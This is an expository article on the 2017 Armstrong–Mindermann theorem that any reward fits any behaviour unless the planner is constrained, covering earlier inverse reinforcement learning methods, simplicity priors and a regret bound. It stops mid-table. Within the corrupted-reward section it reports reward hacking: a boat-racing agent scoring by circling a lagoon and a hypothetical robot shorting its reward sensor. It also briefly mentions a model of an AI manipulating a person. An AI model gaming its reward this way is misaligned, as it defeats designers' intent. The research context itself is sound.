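# The no-free-lunch theorem for splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

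## Inferring rewards from behavior before 2017

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what an agent wants by inferring a reward, a numerical score, from a record of the agent's behavior. The agent may be a taxi driver, a visitor to a website or a mouse in a maze. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behavior that earns a lot of it.

People make mistakes, which makes it harder to infer their rewards from their behavior. Someone who takes the slow road home may like the view or may not know about the fast road, and the driving looks the same either way. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018, first version 2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that any reward fits any behavior if nothing limits how the agent turns its wants into actions. Earlier researchers had avoided this result by assuming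 such limits.

Suppose a driver crosses a city every evening to get home. Each intersection is a state, and each turn she can take there is an action. The result of a turn is a transition, which can be uncertain. If a lift bridge goes up one evening in ten, the turn onto the bridge leads across with probability 0.9 and into a queue with probability 0.1. The states, actions, transition probabilities and a starting point together form a Markov decision process without a reward (MDP/R), which describes the roads and traffic but not the driver's preferences.

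Her policy, written π, is a rule that gives the turn she takes at every intersection, including those she rarely reaches. Her reward function, R, gives a number for each state and action: how much she wants, or minds, making that turn at that place. The value of a policy is the total reward she can expect on the way home if she follows it. Regret is the shortfall against the best she could have done:

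regret of π under R = (highest value that any policy achieves under R) − (value of π under R)

Suppose a driver takes the river road every evening, which takes 27 minutes, although the highway takes 20. If she cares only about time, at one point lost per minute, the best value is −20, hers is −27, and her regret is 7. If the view along the river is worth 10 points to her, the river road scores −17 and her regret is zero. A self-driving car whose engineers used the time-only reward would take the highway and leave her 3 points worse off every evening, while the engineers would calculate that she was better off.

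A car that only copies her policy can't do better than she does, and the copy stops working when the surroundings change. If she moves to another city, a list of turns is useless, but her dislike of left turns and fondness for rivers still apply. Armstrong and Mindermann give both reasons for inferring the reward instead, and add that a reward is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy is, and easier for a person to read. Engineers could write the reward by hand, but hand-written rewards sometimes produce behavior that nobody wanted. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, accordingly describe inverse reinforcement learning as a way to avoid specifying the reward manually.

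### Methods that fix the planner in advance

Armstrong and Mindermann call the function that connects the driver's wants to her turns the planner. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that p(R) = π. It includes all of her good sense, along with her forgetfulness, her false beliefs about the highway and her bad habits. The methods below predate the term, but in each of them researchers assumed a planner, or a handful of planners, before looking at any behavior.

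Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed the best planner there is. Their agent behaves optimally, and they worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

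P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under the action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists how good each state is for an agent that follows π from there on. The inequality therefore means that, from every state, the agent's own move leads on average to a state at least as good as any other move would.

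A computer can easily solve inequalities of this kind, but the solutions always include R = 0, under which every policy is optimal, and usually many other rewards. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among them, picking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favors rewards with few nonzero entries. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but it gives no evidence about which of the tied rewards the agent really has.

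Real drivers don't drive optimally, and methods that look for a wide margin run into trouble when no reward makes the recorded driving both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect agent with one that leans towards good routes without always taking the best. Where every turn leads where it should, the probability that the agent takes a given path is

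P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and the method has to find the weights. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely. A route with a reward one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely, and one with a reward three points higher is about 20 times as likely.

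The general name for such a planner is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. It often appears in a version that works turn by turn, where the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The two versions can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The turn-by-turn formula splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so one route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. "Noisily rational" therefore covers more than one planner, and an observer who assumes the wrong one will mistake an effect of where the routes branch for a preference between them.

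Ziebart and colleagues fitted their formula to GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They then tested it on 7,403 held-out trips, supplying only the start and the destination. The model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.38% for a model that always chose the quickest roads. This is a fair improvement in predicting routes, but none of the measures in the comparison tests whether the fitted weights, which include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, match what the drivers cared about. The guarantee behind the method has the same limit. If the imitator's features match the driver's on average, the imitator does as well as the driver whatever the driver's true weights are, so the guarantee is of little help in finding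 those weights.

Random slips tend to average out over many observations, but systematic mistakes don't. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. Anyone who models this person as noisily rational has to conclude that they like smoking, and every further pack strengthens that conclusion.

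Evans and colleagues instead listed a few biased planners and tested them in a gridworld, a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, two branches of a Donut Store and a Noodle Shop. The main bias on the list is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its worth, and k sets how steep the discount is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the agent prefers $100 today. If both sums are 30 days further away, the agent prefers the $110, because $100 after 30 days counts for about $3.23 and $110 after 31 days for about $3.44. When day 30 arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

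For example, suppose Alice and Beth are walking to lunch and have similar tastes. Alice takes the shortest route to the Cafe, which passes a Donut Store. She hasn't foreseen how much better a donut will seem up close, so she ends up eating there. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Evans and colleagues call Alice's type Naive and Beth's Sophisticated. Their formulas for the two types differ only in how the agent predicts her own later choices. Alice assumes she will keep weighing the restaurants as she does at the start, while Beth knows she will reweigh them at each step and give extra weight to the nearest one.

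Armstrong and Mindermann count six planners here. The two discounting agents and a third with no such discounting can each either know which restaurants are open or hold possibly false beliefs about it. All six choose noisily, by the exponential rule. Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to jointly infer the agent's preferences, its beliefs, its type, the steepness k and the amount of noise from the agent's steps.

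In one test the agent ate at the Donut Store in two episodes and at the Cafe in one. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts. The full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the Cafe, and 54% of 50 people who looked at the same three episodes also thought the agent preferred the Cafe. The agreement is encouraging, but 0.59 is close to chance, and the result was judged against onlookers' opinions, a standard that Evans and colleagues hoped to replace with something better. This was the first method in this line to infer part of the planner from data, though only by selecting from options the researchers had specified beforehand.

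### Rescaling and too few environments

Even a perfectly optimal agent leaves its reward partly open, and Amin and Singh sorted the reasons under two names.

Representational unidentifiability means that different reward numbers can express the same preferences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change how an optimal agent behaves in any possible environment. The multiplier must be positive because a negative one would make the best state the worst. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity affects no decision, and setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 by convention removes it.

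Amin and Singh put the all-zero reward in the same category. No experiment can rule it out, because every behavior is optimal under it. An agent with this reward may therefore act exactly like an agent that has preferences. They count a method as successful if it finds the reward of every agent that has preferences, whatever it outputs for an agent that has none.

Experimental unidentifiability comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest way to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also get some reward from another square, y, that lies on one of the shortest routes. Watching the agent longer in the same maze won't show which is true, but moving the walls will. When x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, the agent goes to y, and the observer learns that y matters and roughly how much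 it matters compared with x.

Amin and Singh prove, by giving a procedure, that an experimenter who can rearrange the transitions at will needs few such experiments. The procedure begins with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs off the states and, in each pair, gives the agent one action that keeps it where it is and another that moves it to the partner state. If an optimal agent in state s chooses to stay, then s is worth at least as much to it as the partner. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the remaining states, so about log₂ d rounds are enough to find the best of d states. A similar tournament finds the worst.

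The experimenter then places the remaining states on the scale between those two. In each state, the agent chooses between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. At that point, 1 − α is the state's reward on the scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter does this for all states in parallel, and the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate.

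Amin and Singh concede that nobody can redesign the world at will like this. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid, with true rewards of up to 10. Across 100 random mazes and a range of settings, the best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 somewhere on the grid, which suggests how much uncertainty about the rewards one environment can leave.

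Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments solves the problem. But this solution assumes that every choice reveals a preference, so if the agent stays in a state, staying must be better. An agent that stayed put out of habit in every comparison would appear to value all states equally.

### Simplicity and the earlier no-free-lunch theorems

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest, and Kolmogorov complexity is one way to define "simplest" exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, compare two strings of a million digits. The phrase "one million ones" completely describes the first. The second records a million coin tosses, and because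 it has no pattern, any description of it will probably take about a million bits.

K depends on the programming language. For example, a language with a built-in command for a million ones gives that string a lower K. But a programmer can write a translator between two languages once and put it in front of every program, so an object's K in one language never differs from its K in the other by more than the length of a translator. K therefore depends on the language only "up to a constant". This constant hardly matters for large objects, but it may matter for small ones. Lattimore and Hutter warn that the choice of machine can make a fairly large difference in an example with 16 data points, and they expect the difference to fade once there are more than a thousand. Another practical drawback is that no program can compute K in general.

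Before any data come in, a simplicity prior gives an explanation of complexity K a weight of about 2 to the power −K. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) illustrate this with a universal computer running a program made of random coin flips. The chance that it outputs a particular function is, up to a constant factor, that function's weight under the prior.

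The prior had already proved useful against the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in 1997 that, averaged over all functions from a set of inputs to a set of outputs, no method of searching for the highest output beats any other. On average, a program that always moves toward higher outputs finds the highest one no sooner than a program that always moves toward lower outputs.

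A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Suppose a program must label things yes or no and has seen some correct labels. Of all the labelings that match those examples, half assign yes to the next case and half assign no. If all labelings are equally likely, the program has learned nothing about the next case. Lattimore and Hutter give the example that, under this assumption, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

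Few people would accept the assumption if they saw it written out, because it puts nearly all of its weight on functions with no pattern. A simplicity prior gives more weight to functions with patterns. For example, "always blue" is a very short program, while "blue until a certain Tuesday, then green" has to specify the date. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some learning methods do better than guessing under such a prior, and Everitt and colleagues proved the corresponding result for search. The no-free-lunch theorems for search hold exactly when functions that take the same values equally often, in any order, are equally likely. A simplicity prior violates this condition because a steadily rising function has a shorter description than the same values shuffled.

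A simplicity prior gives only a small advantage. Lattimore and Hutter call their proposition "extremely weak", and Everitt and colleagues show that, on mild assumptions, no computable search method does much better than random even with the prior. Still, the prior removed the impossibility, and Lattimore and Hutter also showed that choosing the simplest function that fits does well on problems with real structure, given well-chosen examples. So in 2017 there was good reason to try a simplicity prior first when faced with a new no-free-lunch theorem.

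Armstrong and Mindermann knew of a few programs in inverse reinforcement learning that estimated particular features of an agent's reasoning, such as how far ahead an opponent plans in a simple economic game, but of no general framework for inferring a reward from suboptimal behavior. Such a framework, they wrote, would have to infer both the reward and the planner from the policy, which is all that anyone can observe. In the driver's case, it would have to infer from her trips along the river both how much she likes the water and how well she knows the highway. Evans and colleagues had done something similar with six planners. A program that considered every possible planner would need a reason to prefer one planner–reward pair to another, and the obvious candidate was simplicity. It was unclear whether simplicity alone would let the program learn both.

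## The 2017 theorem: every reward fits every policy

Suppose Ruth comes home every evening either rested or tired, and then either exercises or watches television. Exercise leaves her tired the next evening, and television leaves her rested. She exercises whenever she's rested and watches television whenever she's tired, with no exceptions, so her evenings alternate. The two states, the two actions and the transitions form a very small MDP/R, and her policy fits on one line:

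π(rested) = exercise, π(tired) = television

A woman's friends think she wants to keep fit but gives in and stays on the sofa when she's worn out. Her neighbor thinks she does exactly what she likes every evening. Watching her for another year won't show which of them is right, because both explanations already predict every evening correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can happen with any behavior and any reward.

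In the theorem's setup, every reward lies between −1 and 1, and the person always takes the same action in the same state. A planner is then like a table with a row for every reward Ruth could have. Each row gives the policy she would follow if that reward were hers. An observer sees only the policy in the row for her actual reward, and doesn't know which row that is.

A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with Ruth's policy π when p(R) = π, that is, when someone who has that reward and plans that way would spend her evenings as Ruth does.

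Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows π completely, which no real observer does. This assumption separates learning the policy from interpreting it, and their theorem is about interpretation.

### The theorem and its proof

The result has two halves, which became Theorem 1 in the version that Armstrong and Mindermann published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018):

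(a) For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

(b) For every planner p and every policy π that p returns for at least one reward, there is a reward R such that p(R) = π.

To prove (a), let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Then p(R) = π for the given reward R. To prove (b), let R be any reward for which p returns π. There is at least one such reward.

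Only (b) has a condition. A planner that returns "television every evening" for every reward can't explain Ruth's behavior, because she sometimes exercises. Her behavior therefore rules out some planners, but it doesn't rule out any rewards. Ruth might hate exercise, enjoy it only when she's exhausted, or want nothing at all, and the planner from the first proof makes each of these rewards fit what she does.

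Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof "trivial", but the result matters because observing more behavior can't show which compatible pair is correct. When two scientific theories fit all the data so far, a new measurement can usually separate them. Two compatible pairs give the same policy, so they agree about what Ruth does tonight, next year and on evenings she will never live through. Watching her can only teach an observer about parts of π they don't yet know, so an observer who knows all of π can already predict all her actions and learns nothing by watching them.

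Amin and Singh dealt with a similar difficulty by changing the environment, for example by moving the walls of the maze. This works for an optimal agent, but Ruth may not be optimal. If an experimenter sends her to live in a house with a swimming pool, she faces new states, and her policy extends to cover them. A planner that returns this extended policy for every reward then fits every reward again. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat this as a new kind of unidentifiability, separate from those caused by rescaling rewards and by having too few environments. In the abstract of the 2018 version, they claim that observing the policy in enough environments cannot resolve it.

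Random slips play no part in this. Ruth is perfectly consistent, so a method that averages out noise has nothing to average.

### Five accounts of the same evenings

Each pair in the table below is compatible with Ruth's policy. The last column gives her regret, assuming she starts rested and each evening counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 every evening adds up to 10.

| Pair | Reward when rested (exercise, television) | Reward when tired (exercise, television) | How the planner chooses | Regret |
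|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (ṗ, Ṙ) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Higher reward when rested, television when tired | 4.7 |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | π, whatever the reward | 0 |
| Rational (greedy, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest immediate reward | 0 |
| Anti-rational (anti-greedy, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest immediate reward | 10 |
| Negated intended (−ṗ, −Ṙ) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lower reward when rested, television when tired | 5.3 |

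The intended pair is the friends' account. Ruth wants to exercise whether she's rested or tired. She chooses sensibly when she's rested, but when she's tired she turns on the television out of habit. Exercising every evening would be worth 10 to her. She exercises every other evening, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3, so she loses about 4.7 by watching television on tired evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair "reasonable" or "plausible", meaning that it matches people's ideas of what she wants and where she goes wrong. The definition of compatibility doesn't distinguish it from other compatible pairs.

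The indifferent planner p_π from the proof, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, describes Ruth as wanting nothing. In this description, she exercises by reflex and can't make a mistake, because no evening could have gone better or worse for her.

For the rational pair, anyone who knows the policy can write down a reward that pays Ruth for following it:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

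The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In each state, the action π takes has reward 1 and the alternative has reward 0, so the planner returns π. This is the neighbor's account, in which Ruth likes exercise when she's rested and television when she's tired, and never makes a mistake.

The greedy planner looks only at tonight, but R_π also accounts for Ruth's behavior if she thinks about tomorrow. No action earns more than 1 under R_π, and π earns 1 every evening, so no policy can beat its discounted total of 10. If Ruth watched television on one rested evening and then went back to her routine, she would get 0 that evening and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the later ones. This argument doesn't depend on the transitions, so it would hold even if exercise left her rested. A planner that looks as far ahead as possible therefore also returns π for R_π, so Ruth's behavior doesn't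 show whether she thinks ahead.

Negating both the planner and the reward reverses this account without changing Ruth's behavior. Under −R_π, she dislikes exercise when she's rested and television when she's tired. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so every evening she makes the mistake of doing what she dislikes. Doing the opposite would earn her 0, but her policy earns −10, the lowest total that −R_π allows, so she is as bad as possible at getting what she wants.

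The same two signs work on the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negated planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), which gives

(−ṗ)(−Ṙ) = ṗ(Ṙ) = π

On this account Ruth dislikes exercise. She gets what she wants when she watches television on a tired evening, though only through habit, and she makes a mistake when she exercises on a rested one. Every compatible pair of planner and reward has a mirror image like this. So the friends would need a reason other than Ruth's behavior to believe their account rather than its mirror image.

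The indifferent, rational and anti-rational pairs are degenerate. Anyone can build them mechanically from π without knowing what exercise is, and each takes little more to describe than π itself. R_π would also be useless in the house with the pool, because it is only Ruth's old policy rewritten in ones and zeros. But choosing the wrong account of her behavior could do her a great deal of harm. A program designed to help Ruth should coax her off the sofa on tired evenings if her friends are right, leave her alone if the neighbor is right, and hide her running shoes on rested evenings if the mirror image is right.

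### Counting the planners

The first half of the theorem guarantees at least one planner for each reward. It doesn't rule out that some rewards fit Ruth's behavior under many more planners than others, which would make her behavior some evidence for those rewards. A small count, which is not in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, shows that if all planners are equally likely, her behavior doesn't favor any reward over another.

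Ruth's reward has four entries, so if each entry can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rewards. With two actions in each of two states, there are 2² = 4 policies. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 81 rewards, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. A particular reward fits under every planner that assigns it the policy π. Such a planner can assign any policy to each of the other 80 rewards, so there are 4⁸⁰ of them for each of the 81 rewards. The friends' reward, the neighbor's reward and the reward under which Ruth wants nothing therefore each fit under a quarter of all planners.

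Bayes' rule turns the count into a result about belief:

P(R | π) ∝ P(π | R) × P(R)

The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with reward R would behave as Ruth does. Nobody can calculate it from R alone, because it depends on how that person plans. If the planner and the reward are independent before anyone sees the behavior, it is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(p) × [p(R) = π]

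The bracket is 1 when the planner returns π for that reward and 0 when it doesn't. If all planners are equally likely, the sum is 4⁸⁰/4⁸¹ = 1/4 for every reward. Because this factor is the same for every reward, an observer who starts out 70% sure of the friends' reward is still 70% sure after learning everything Ruth would ever do.

A reader of Armstrong's October 2017 forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asked whether a finite number of compatible pairs would at least tell us something about what the agent values. Armstrong answered that the indifferent planner makes every reward compatible. In Ruth's case, the observer can rule out three quarters of all planner–reward pairs, but the same number drop out for each reward. If every pair starts out equally likely, the observer's beliefs about the reward therefore stay the same, while the indifferent planner p_π becomes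 four times as probable as before, because it returns π for all 81 rewards and an average planner does so for about 20. Only the planners that never return π, roughly one in 13 billion, are ruled out altogether.

Few people would accept that all planners are equally likely. The older no-free-lunch theorems drew the same complaint, and it is just as fair here, but it applies only to the count, because the theorem itself involves no prior. As an example of a different prior, suppose the observer is certain that Ruth is greedy and that she watches television when two actions tie. Then 18 of the 81 rewards fit. The friends' reward is among the 63 that don't, since a greedy woman who wanted exercise when tired would get up and exercise.

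Now suppose the observer thinks Ruth is equally likely to be greedy or anti-greedy. Then 36 rewards fit, and the negative of each is also among the 36. If all 81 rewards were equally likely at the start, the observer has learned that on rested evenings Ruth cares whether she exercises or watches television, but not which she prefers. The evenings are the same in both cases, so the different conclusions come entirely from the observer's assumptions about her planner.

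Armstrong and Mindermann found a milder case of this in the restaurant experiments of Evans and colleagues, where some of the results were of the form "either the choices are very noisy or the agent is Naive". High noise looks the same as a reward that varies little from one restaurant to the next. Under the exponential rule for noisy choices, doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every reward. The data therefore narrow down the combination of planner and reward, but not the reward alone. Evans and colleagues still inferred preferences fairly well, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to their considering only six planners, none of them anti-rational. They don't intend this as a criticism, because some assumption of this kind is necessary.

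They compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The reward corresponds to the "ought" and the behavior to the "is", and inferring the reward from the behavior requires an assumption about how people's wants affect their actions.

### From forum posts to preprint

Armstrong worked out much of this in public on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss early ideas. His index of posts, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, lists two models from the same week in September 2016, one of human irrationality and one in which an AI system manipulates a person with heroin. Copies of the post that introduced the argument about pairs are dated 13 and 24 October 2017. By the end of November he had added posts on manipulation, why bias is a worse problem than noise, regret as a clue to what people want, and simplicity.

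The October post starts with a machine, H, instead of a person. H has two buttons, 0 and 1, and an outsider has a third, X. H presses 0 every turn at first, and switches to its other button each time the outsider presses X. It shuts off after a large number of turns.

That is H's entire program, and Armstrong asks what H wants. Perhaps H wants to press button 0, in which case X interferes with it, as coercive brain surgery would with a person. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, in which case X frees it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or X may change which button H enjoys, in which case H is rational throughout. A later reader asked why Armstrong considered these rewards more natural than a constant reward or the total number of presses of either button, both of which also fit H.

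The example is useful because everyone can read H's whole program, and the question of what H wants is still open. With a person, one can hope that the answer is hidden somewhere in the brain. For humans, Armstrong supposes that the observer has studied the brain's wiring too. He briefly grants that we might learn more from the wiring than from the policy, but adds that this would require extra assumptions.

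One reader of another copy of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* replied that H has no reward and the framework doesn't apply to it, just as nobody asks what a pen prefers when it leaves marks on paper until someone retracts the tip. Armstrong asked what would make the framework apply, since many human values that people haven't examined closely behave rather like H and shift with considerations that may or may not be relevant. The reader suggested that an agent has a reward if it works by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing the one that maximizes some score, as a chess computer does. For anything else, a reward is like the epicycles that let astronomers keep the Earth at the center of the solar system, which can fit anything if there are enough of them.

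This is a good answer, and it probably explains why the question seems silly for pens. But it sets a condition on the agent's internal workings, and the same reader accepted that an agent that met this condition could behave exactly like H, so someone who observed only the agent's behavior couldn't tell whether the condition held.

Another reader proposed a tournament of chess programs with private preferences. Some would rather lose with both bishops on the board than win without them, and others would accept a loss to capture a rook. The reader thought a good opponent could guess these preferences from the early moves. Armstrong asked whether a program that protects its bishops has the goal of keeping them, or has the goal of winning and a programming error that makes it overvalue bishops. The reader then conceded that even when a program passes up a winning move, one could argue that it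 made a mistake.

The reader then suggested assuming that people learn, which is a weaker assumption than rationality. For example, a toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket might at first eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably eat the cupcake and smile. If practice makes people better at getting what they want, this shift shows that the toddler prefers the cupcake, and the crying and smiling also start to count as evidence.

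Most people would draw the same conclusion, and the assumption is much easier to believe than perfect rationality, but it is still an assumption about the planner. A toddler who wanted the cricket and got steadily worse at choosing it would produce the same fifty trials. A policy like Ruth's, with one fixed action per state, can't represent this kind of learning, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their results also hold for policies that depend on the past.

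The formal theorem in Armstrong's October post was about the complexity of planner-reward pairs, and he mentioned only in passing that the indifferent planner fits any reward. He and Mindermann made this a separate theorem in the preprint they first released in December 2017, under the heading "weak no free lunch". They also discussed the outsider's button again, giving manipulative advertising as a mild example and drug injections and coercive brain surgery as extreme ones.

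To model such cases, they add a hidden switch to every state. When the switch is off, the person follows a policy that is optimal for her reward, and when it is on, she follows one that is optimal for a different reward that the manipulator chose. They then consider two planners and two rewards. One planner is always rational, while the manipulator takes over the other when the switch is on. One reward is her original reward, and the other changes with the switch.

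Three of these four pairs fit her behavior. She may have been rational throughout while her wants changed. The manipulator may have overridden her and left her original wants in place. Or her wants may have changed, and the override may by coincidence make her do exactly what she now wants. Only the pair with the rational planner and the original reward fails, because it predicts the same behavior whether the switch is on or off. Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as an action that puts a person in a situation where her policy has high regret under her reward. This matches the ordinary idea of manipulation well, but an observer must already know her reward to apply the definition, and so can't use it to detect manipulation from behavior alone.

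The argument over what the theorem means for practice resumed when the researcher Rohin Shah included Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* in a series of posts on value learning. One reader gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves in the gut instead. The anti-rational and negated pairs imply that the reader wanted the stabbing, and the zero reward implies that the reader valued both outcomes equally. The reader thought this was reason enough to reject them all.

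The sandwich alone doesn't count against these pairs, because it also fits someone who wants to be stabbed and keeps failing. We reject them because we know that hardly anyone wants to be stabbed, which is an assumption about rewards that the reader supplied. It's an excellent assumption, though, and the reader's point was that we have plenty more like it, so needing assumptions is not a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning.

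Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints would eliminate the pairs in his post. He replied that excluding any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that a vast number of other rewards would remain. He still wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, but he said that nobody had defined the natural assumptions in nearly enough detail, and that his own attempt was turning out to be "a long and complicated process".

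## The regret bound taken from corrupted rewards, 2017

Ruth's evenings fit every possible reward, so a program that watches her can't learn what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it also can't hedge by finding a course of action that turns out tolerably well whatever she wants. They used a lower bound on regret from research on robots with faulty reward sensors.

### A robot that can't trust its reward

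In May 2017, seven months before the preprint of the no-free-lunch theorem, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues released *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They asked how an agent should behave if the reward it sees may differ from the one its designers intended. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

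In their setup, every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reading that the agent sees:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing where the sensor works. The agent sees only the readings, but its regret depends on the true reward. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have under any combination of true reward and corruption that the designers consider possible.

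Their Theorem 11 shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each explanation of the observed rewards with its mirror image. For example, the robot might observe a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes.

| Activity | Reading | True reward if the shower sensor is faulty | True reward in the mirror image |
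|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the mirror image, the shower really is wonderful and the kitchen sensor reports a true reward of 0.2 as 0.8. The readings are the same in both cases, so the robot behaves the same way. An hour in the shower earns it 0 in the first case and 1 in the mirror image, while an hour of baking earns it 0.8 and 0.2. However it divides its time, its totals in the two cases add up to 1 per hour. The best possible totals are 0.8 and 1 per hour, which add up to 1.8, so its two regrets add up to 0.8 per hour. It therefore loses at least 0.4 per hour in at least one of the cases, which is half of what the worst choice would lose.

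For any reward and corruption, the mirror image is

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The two changes cancel, so the reading stays the same. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because if rewards can be corrupted in any way, the readings are effectively unrelated to the true reward.

### An unknown planner in place of an unknown fault

A program that watches Ruth sees her actions but gets no reward readings. Her planner turns her reward into actions, much as the robot's sensor turns the true reward into readings. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person's policy as a "corrupted" version of the policy that would be best for her. A program that considers every possible planner is in the same position as a robot that considers every possible sensor fault.

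The negated planner also has the same form as C⁻, with −R in place of 1 − R because rewards now run from −1 to 1. The change of range is harmless because Everitt and colleagues say in the shorter IJCAI version of their paper that they use rewards from 0 to 1 only for simplicity.

The two settings differ. A corruption function works on one state at a time, while a planner takes the whole reward function as input, so what Ruth does when she's tired can depend on what she wants when she's rested. The robot also collects its readings as it moves, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the person's policy from the start. But the proof needs only a mirror image that produces the same data, and both settings have one.

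### The bound and its proof

Let σ be the policy the program follows on Ruth's behalf, and π the policy it has seen her follow. Write V(σ, R) for the value of σ if her reward is R, and V*(R) for the highest value any policy achieves under R. The regret is Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R).

The bound says that for every σ,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × (max over R and σ′ of Reg(σ′, R))

The left side is the largest regret that a program following σ can have. The maximum on the right is also taken over policies, so it is the largest regret that any program can have.

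To prove it, take any reward R and its negative. The value of a policy is an expected sum of rewards, so changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of the value:

V(σ, −R) = −V(σ, R)

When we add the regrets of σ under R and −R, its values therefore cancel:

Reg(σ, R) + Reg(σ, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R)

The right side doesn't contain σ, so a different policy can move regret from one reward to the other but can't reduce the total. Two numbers can't both be less than half their sum, so σ has a regret of at least ½(V*(R) + V*(−R)) under R or −R.

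The best policy for −R is the worst policy for R, so V*(−R) is minus the lowest value that any policy has under R. The sum V*(R) + V*(−R) is therefore the gap between the values of the best and worst policies under R, which is the greatest regret possible under that reward. If R is chosen to make this gap as wide as possible, the sum equals the maximum on the right side of the bound, and σ has regret of at least half that maximum under R or −R. Both rewards are allowed because the range from −1 to 1 is symmetric.

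### Booking a class for Ruth

Suppose the program's only decision is whether to book Ruth an exercise class tonight or leave her evening free. The problem has one state and two actions. In the worst cases, one action has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1.

| What the program does | Regret if she wants the class | Regret if she wants the evening free |
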